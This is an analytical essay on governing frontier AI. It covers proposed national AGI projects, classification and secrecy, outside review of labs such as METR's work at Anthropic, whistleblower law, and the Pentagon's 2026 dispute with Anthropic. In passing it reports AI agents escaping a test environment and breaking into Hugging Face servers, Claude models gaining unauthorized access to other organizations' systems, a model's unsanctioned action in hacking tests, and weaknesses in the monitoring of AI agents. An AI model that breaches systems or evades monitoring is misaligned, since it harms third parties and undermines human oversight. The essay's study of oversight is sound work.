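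The Harrises also admit to a conflict they cannot resolve. To prevent leaks, only a small group can know enough to make the big decisions, but they call a small group with that much power "a recipe for the worst kind of corruption". They want the project to answer to elected representatives, as the armed forces do, but they don't say how. Much of their chapter on command lists questions for the project's designers, such as how many people must sign and who checks the signers.

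Their funding advice makes the conflict worse. They recommend "no-year" funding, which an agency can carry over from year to year, and concede that Congress gives up some power by granting it. Public money would also go mainly to security, control and oversight, so if Congress cut the budget to rein in the project, it would mostly be cutting the safeguards.

The project would be hard to monitor in other ways too. The Harrises want its data centers far from cities, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal secrets. They also insist that the project include secret operations against Chinese AI projects from the first day. They argue that visible democratic oversight would help the United States win over other countries. That may be true, but those countries would have to take much of the oversight on trust.

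### Seven safety features and secrecy

Hastings-Woodhouse asked what a government project to centralize AGI development would need, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. Her paper announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI behave as intended. It should stay able to abandon the race if this proves too hard. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She doubts that an advantage can be used this way, and says that if it can't, leaders should turn to diplomacy.

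Seven features are meant to put these priorities into practice. The right-hand column below is a judgment about how each feature would fare if the research were classified, and is not part of her paper.

| Feature | What it would do | Under classification |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Bring warnings from technical staff to leaders quickly, and protect dissenters | Works inside the project; staff cannot take secret evidence to the press or uncleared experts |
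| Pause protocols | Let staff or leaders stop work, and require a safety argument before each new stage | Works, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ignored a pause |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to block new models or wider permissions for AI | Works if members get clearances, at some cost to their independence |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams inspect risk management and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Works |
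| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and prepare for crises such as theft, attack or an internal power grab | Works better, since it needs intelligence |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries keep an AI agreement | Fails unless this work stays open to other countries |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI may do in research, and direct it toward safety | Works, but safety discoveries stay inside |

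She gives the most detail on reporting. Technical teams would report every few months, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set amount. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The labs already had such thresholds. OpenAI's was the strictest and called for new tests at every doubling. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so leaders have time to act.

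For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. Despite its secrecy, in its first year the system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning helps only if the person who receives it wants to know, so she would add a dissent channel that must settle complaints as well as record them. A representative would speak for the person complaining, who could stay anonymous.

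Most of the features can survive classification because they operate inside the project. This also weakens them, since nearly everyone who could say no would work for the project or need a clearance that the government could withdraw. The board comes closest to an outside check because Congress would give it binding powers. To oversee an earlier secret program, Congress created a joint committee of both houses in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and required the new atomic agency to keep it informed. A board backed by a similar committee would be much harder to ignore than one that answered only to the president.

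The board might also help answer MIRI's objection that the leaders of a race have no incentive to call it off, because the board's members would not be running the race. But they would work among people who were, and would read the same alarming intelligence about China.

### An allied project

The other way to check a national project is to share it with other nations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies should carry out the largest training runs. He prefers this to a project led by big technology companies or by a single state, and thinks it could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse.

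He is persuasive about legitimacy. Someone who wanted to use the AI for private ends would have to deceive or defy several governments, which is probably why Forethought also wanted allied countries to help oversee any central project. The ranking is weaker on security. The partnership would bring training runs together in heavily protected facilities, which would be a real improvement, since Belfield thought in 2024 that no company had reached even RAND's third security level. But a purely American project could do the same. Including allies would mean that more governments' vetting has to work, and Britain's failed with Klaus Fuchs.

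Belfield would build the partnership gradually. Governments would first require companies to assess the risks of a large training run, protect their weights, report on how they use big data centers, and submit models for independent tests before release. An international agency would then monitor these national rules, and only countries that followed them could import the most advanced chips. The partnership would start with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later. State control would increase from testing and inspection to mandatory security and then to government direction, and a government could stop at any point.

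He argues that chips make this enforceable because, at many steps of their supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each item of nuclear equipment that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He assumes that better AI will keep requiring more chips, and accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if a breakthrough in training methods changed that.

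The main difficulty is that the institutions may take too long to build. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, while Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030. Allies would also remember that after the Second World War, Congress cut Britain off from atomic secrets that British scientists had helped discover.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in the US Senate. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

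The bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, which would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and training details. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests for dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign enemies, and arrange classified outside assessments "to the extent feasible". Within 360 days, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

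One clause requires the department to develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The clause attracted attention, but it would not allow the government to take over a company. The bill would make testing and inspection compulsory, which is the second of the five degrees.

The bill could make model weights harder to secure, and securing them was not the senators' main concern. If the Energy Department asked for a model's weights, there would be another copy for a spy to steal. The department has guarded nuclear secrets for decades and may be better than the labs at keeping weights safe, but the bill contains no rules for how the department must protect what it receives.

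MIRI had rejected a national AGI project in May, but a writer on its governance team's site welcomed the bill in November. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, took the nationalization clause as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since a government might also take over a lab to stop its work. The author saw two gaps in the bill, which does nothing about superintelligence built abroad and doesn't require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The second gap is large because a company could run a dangerous model on its own machines for a year without breaking this law, and a thief could steal the weights at any time while it did.

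Libertarians objected that the bill would give officials control over new technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* warned that compliance would take time and money that companies needed to keep America ahead. It quoted Dean Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

The bill is milder than Ball fears. Developers must participate and hand over what the department requests, but they don't have to pass a test, and no clause lets the secretary ban a model for being dangerous. Ball's worry still has some basis, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on how often the department may ask for more. An official who wanted to delay a release could probably do so. The appeals judges in *Bernstein* objected to much the same flaws in the encryption rules.

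Reason wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass as written, and it has not yet passed. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Attention has moved to other proposals. In September 2026 senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The next month the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) introduced six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills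 on frontier AI, not including S. 2938. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model's release, so Ball's phrase fits them better than the bill he was describing.

Safety groups were asking for something similar. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and others called for binding, government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter does not call for government ownership or a central project.

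### Examiners inside private labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) comes closest to giving the state a permanent presence in the labs while leaving them privately owned. The proposal names no author or organization, so readers cannot tell who would back it in Congress.

Under the plan, federal agencies would first take six months to produce a common scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities by how dangerous they are, and health officials do the same for laboratories that handle germs. Unlike under Hammond's tiers, even the riskiest AI work would stay where it is.

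Teams of federal examiners would then be stationed at the companies that build the most advanced models, as they are at big banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models. While a company was still building a model, they would test whether the safeguards matched the danger and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content or business decisions.

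This plan has advantages over S. 2938. Examiners who come to the lab wouldn't need to take away a copy of the weights, and they could see models that a company was training or using internally, closing one of the gaps that MIRI's author had found. They could also talk to researchers every day, as the Harrises wanted, without the labs having to merge. The plan combines testing and inspection with mandatory security, without classifying the research.

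But the plan doesn't say whether the examiners, who are supposed to "identify and address" risks, could stop a training run or a release if they found a serious problem. It also doesn't say which agency would employ them. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to share its views, and each would be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Both risks seem smaller than those of a merged project, and rotating the examiners would help reduce them.

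The last part of the plan would require companies to test AI independently before it is used for high-risk military and intelligence work, and to tell the government about known risks. A company that knowingly hid a serious danger could be liable for the resulting harm. Legal protections meant for makers of conventional weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

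A private version of the federal examiners is already being set up. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported in September 2026 that the heads of frontier labs had agreed to host independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. It recommended that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The White House has gone further and given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Auditors have an obvious reason to be lenient with a company that pays them. Federal examiners wouldn't depend on the company for a fee, but the November plan doesn't require them to publish their findings.

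## What secrecy does to outside review, 2025 to 2026

Many safety advocates would be dissatisfied with federal examiners who could see nearly everything in a lab but did not have to publish any of it. They want outsiders to check a lab's models, other scientists to be able to dispute the results, and voters to be able to react to them.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a detailed argument against secrecy, whether a company or a government imposes it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the project, which is a forecasting group.

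### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo guessed that labs were announcing new capabilities three to nine months after first achieving them. He expected their leaders to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. AI that could do research would also make the secret easier to keep, since fewer people would need to know it.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Its members would want to believe that they had not been running huge risks, and many possible remedies would take time and money. Outside experts could help, but the White House would hesitate to call them in because any of them might leak.

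Outsiders could not object to decisions they knew nothing about. Kokotajlo points to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He also suggests a cynical reason for a lab's leaders to tell the president early about a dangerous technology. If they ask for help keeping it from China, the president will be inclined to see a later whistleblower as a traitor.

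He thinks the most likely result is an AI that insiders trust but shouldn't. He worries most about failures that the AI tries to hide, since even one could be catastrophic once the AI has wide access. If the AI turns out to be safe, the same few insiders will hold unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo's point about the number of reviewers is the most persuasive. Several teams with different ideas will probably find more hidden flaws than one team. But his estimate that openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower is only a guess. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model also learn less than people who can examine its training. And he concedes that the same small group would make the decisions, though it would hear from more people first.

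### What a rival or a thief could use

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be dangerous because it would speed up the race. He changed his mind when he came to expect that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American labs were doing. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

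He still wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. His proposals are that labs should:

- publish the scores of their best internal models once those models pass certain benchmarks;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the lab;
- publish a safety case, meaning a written argument that the lab is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date;
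- let employees criticize the safety case online without asking the company first.

His answer about rivals is more convincing for China than for competing American companies, which have no intelligence service. One reader of the essay objected that such disclosures would show other labs which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the answers. Another replied that people in the industry already know most of what is going on. Which reader is right depends on what is disclosed. The ratings below are rough judgments.

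| What a lab might disclose | Help to someone stealing weights | Help to a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of its best internal models | Some: shows which lab is worth robbing | Some: shows what is possible |
| The argument that a model is safe | Almost none | Little |
| Incidents, once the lab has fixed the flaw | Little | Little |
| Current gaps in security and monitoring | A great deal | Little |
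| Training methods and computing budgets | Little | A great deal |
| Monitored access to a model | Little | Some: a rival can train on the answers |

Kokotajlo's list does not include the two most harmful disclosures, those of security gaps and training methods. Hiding test scores also helps a lab less than it might expect, because outsiders can draw conclusions from silence. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and inferred that the research had become secret.

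A safety case may depend on facts that a lab has good reason to withhold. If a lab argues that a model is safe because staff would catch any misbehavior, readers cannot judge the argument without knowing how often the monitoring fails. Anthropic and its outside reviewers faced this problem in 2026.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its reviews have sometimes led to changes in them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

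Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. It argues that a misaligned model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the company's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other access for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

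The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason will stop applying as models improve, and the reviewers put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

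The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. From these, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic admits in the public report that monitoring does not cover all use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, but describes the specific weaknesses only in the internal version. Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The precaution was sensible, but it left the public with too favorable a picture of one of the main safeguards.

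Preparing for outside review can expose problems before the reviewers read anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while collecting records to give to METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

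On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team of six from METR would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. The company gave up its veto over what the team publishes, but it can still demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Six people with this much access may well learn more than Kokotajlo's 10,000 could from the outside, but they bring far fewer independent ideas.

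METR's next findings showed how much a company can still withhold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

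METR conducted its own study between August and October, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publicly reported its main conclusion, that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

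Review after the fact is also slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgment came out sixteen weeks after July 15.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR cannot be a real check because it has too few staff, too many friends at the labs and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses the social ties and says that it shares a research center with some lab employees. Its blunt October review is some evidence that it can still speak frankly despite these ties. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn study,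 and no law would have stopped it from declining all of them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also at the center of a dispute at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

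On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied wrongdoing in an October 8 open letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI defended the firings the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

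OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what they had shared or with whom.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported more detail from the researchers. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

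An outsider cannot settle this because the evidence is the information that OpenAI calls sensitive. The accounts may also be compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to METR could still tell it more than company policy allows, and a company could enforce a real policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

The dispute affects other employees regardless of who is right. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. OpenAI did not say publicly where the limit was, so a cautious employee will tell outside evaluators less than the rules permit. Even if METR is free to publish whatever it likes about a lab, it may learn little if the staff are afraid to talk to it.

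### What classification would change

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted outsiders with contracts, redactions and dismissals. Classification would let the government decide who reviews a lab, what reviewers may publish and how severely to punish a leak.

Every evaluator who worked with classified material would need a clearance, which the government generally grants only to citizens. METR could no longer decide on its own who was best qualified to examine a model. A critic such as Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can send METR away, would have the same objection to a government that ran the labs and chose their reviewers.

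Cleared reviewers could not publish classified findings, and they might not be able to describe what they had left out. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions is valuable because readers at least learn that important evidence exists. People with access to the most sensitive secrets also agree to submit later writing for official review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

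Under the Espionage Act, giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the defense that a leak served the public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs but could publish a letter within days. If the disputed material had been classified, they could still have complained in general terms, but sending the material to METR might have put them in prison.

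The effect on outside review depends largely on what the government would classify. If it classified only training methods, outsiders could still test a model's behavior and publish the results. The president's order on classification forbids officials to use secrecy to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But officials themselves decide whether they are complying, and the people best placed to challenge them are those who already have access to the classified information.

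### The case for cleared inspectors

Supporters of classified review can fairly reply that public review covers little today. METR could not try Anthropic's unreleased models during its autumn study, and most labs show outsiders less than Anthropic does. A law could give cleared inspectors access that a company has no right to refuse.

Assessing some dangers also requires secret knowledge. If a model proposes a design for a nuclear weapon, only people who know how such weapons work can tell whether the design would work. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and the agency and the company developed a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Government experts supplied a list of warning signs that company staff could use. The weapons data stayed secret, and Anthropic could tell the public about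 the filter and how well it worked.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, works both in public and in secret. It leads a task force that includes defense, energy and intelligence officials, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published only a handful, and the NSA has reviewed models without disclosing its findings. CAISI's testers may know more about some models than METR does, but voters can't tell whether they do.

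Government testers can publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute, which works with intelligence agencies, was able to report publicly that Claude Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action during the institute's hacking tests, because nobody had classified the result.

Congress can also see a great deal when it insists. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read more than six million pages of CIA records for their study of the agency's interrogation of prisoners, far more than any journalist could have obtained. CIA employees went as far as searching the committee's computers. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, years after the interrogations ended, and the full report is still classified.

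Legislators who know about a secret program may still be unable to object to it publicly. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on that committee, knew by 2011 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could warn the public only that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock them. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked it. Kokotajlo's worry about Congress therefore applies even when some of its members have clearances.

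Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have a legal right to their agencies' records and can often publish at least a summary of their findings. An AI project ought to have an inspector general. But a president can remove them. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 at once in January 2025, and a government racing to build AGI might especially resent a critical watchdog.

Cleared inspectors would therefore be useful alongside public review, but they could not adequately replace it. They could examine training methods, weapons knowledge and current security gaps, the information most useful to rivals and thieves. Safety cases, test results and past incidents could mostly stay public. Officials would have to keep classification narrow, though in fields classified earlier they often found it safer to withhold too much.

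### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who see something dangerous have different options under each arrangement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some lab employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide.

| Arrangement | Whom an employee can tell with protection | Main weakness |
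|---|---|---|
| Private lab, California law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Covers only staff who handle the most serious safety risks |
| Private lab, Grassley's bill | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and people inside the company | Is still only a bill |
| Defense contractor | Inspectors general, members of Congress and certain officials | Gives no new right to disclose classified information |
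| Intelligence agency or its contractor | An inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees | The agency's head controls part of the route |

The California law would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI. It protects reports to the authorities and inside the company but does not mention independent evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger has no clear protection under it. Extending the law to cover reports to them would be a fairly small change. Grassley's bill would also protect reports of security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, so it should appeal to China hawks.

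The written rules for secret programs appear stronger, but they don't guarantee that Congress receives a complaint promptly. A worker can take an urgent complaint to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks, and the committees received it only after the dispute had become public.

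Retaliation is also harder to fight when a job depends on a clearance. A 2014 law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful complaint, but the employee must appeal within the executive branch. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board hearing federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and judges have generally declined to review them since. A researcher fired by a private lab can sue the company and work for a competitor, but one who loses a clearance in a classified field may have no other employer to go to.

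## The Pentagon, Anthropic and talk of nationalization, February to November 2026

In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The dispute was over whether a lab that works for the military may refuse any of its demands. Theft of model weights was not at issue, because Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and its models already ran on classified networks. Within months, politicians and writers were also debating whether the government should own the labs.

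### The two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

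In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusals on February 26. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life, and he thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that they might prove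 critical to national defense, but considered current AI too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved. Better models could one day remove that objection, but they will make the surveillance problem worse.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to have weapons that operated without human involvement, DW reported. He still insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two sides were close in practice if both meant what they said, though Fortune (2026) noted that they might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with "legalese" that would let it disregard the limits at will.

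Anthropic could enforce the limits only through its contracts, since it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude or switch the model off. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer in combat cannot wait for that permission. If Michael's account is right, this demand is the Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

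### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until the end of the afternoon on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

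Amodei refused two days later and called the threats contradictory, since one treated his company as a danger to national security and the other its product as essential. The threats were less contradictory than he suggested, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to fear that its supplier will withdraw it, though the sensible response to that fear is to find a second supplier.

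On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country," not an AI company. Hegseth then issued an order barring every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the armed forces. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

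The formal designation, dated March 3, was the first the government had applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They did not reach one, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

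The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether it could have. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab writing as jhallard, traces the act's use from steel and ships to medical supplies during Covid and, most recently, strategic minerals. In most of these cases the government redirected physical goods or paid companies to make more of them.

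A president can use the act to make a company accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and use loans and purchases to expand production. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

The act's reach over an AI lab depends on what the government demands. The easier case is a demand for the model a lab already sells, but without the contractual limits, because the product exists. Even then, the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government would answer that a supplier's terms cannot override national defense.

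The government might instead want a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. The same rules generally allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply. As jhallard notes, it is unclear whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, even one as well defined as a ventilator or a mask. Nobody can specify a model's behavior that precisely. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the digital rights group EFF (2026) also argued that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If courts agreed, an order to retrain Claude would compel speech as well as work.

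The act does not let a president confiscate a company. The original version included a power to requisition property in return for compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress could authorize the seizure of a lab, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for it.

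### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the same decision in two courts. It won in California on August 27 and lost in Washington on September 25.

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found no evidence of such a risk. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But once Anthropic delivers a model, the model does not change and the company can't access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier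 than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael's friendly email the day after the designation did not suggest that he considered the company a saboteur. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the government should have heard from the company before acting. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

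The appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law in this case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the military could not keep using an old version forever.

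| Question | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, the law is about adversaries | No, the law covers any person |
| Was there a risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Yes, because Anthropic controls how new versions behave |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
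| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, Anthropic had a hearing afterwards and lost |

The two rulings can both stand. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Had the Pentagon declined to renew its contracts with Anthropic, the practical result would have been similar without the designation, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business.

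The weakness of the majority's reasoning is that it applies to every AI company. All of them shape their models in training, so on this reading any of them could "manipulate" a product, and the secretary can pick which to exclude. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Judge Karen Henderson made a related objection in her dissent, that the law was aimed at deception and subversion and the majority had extended it to a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

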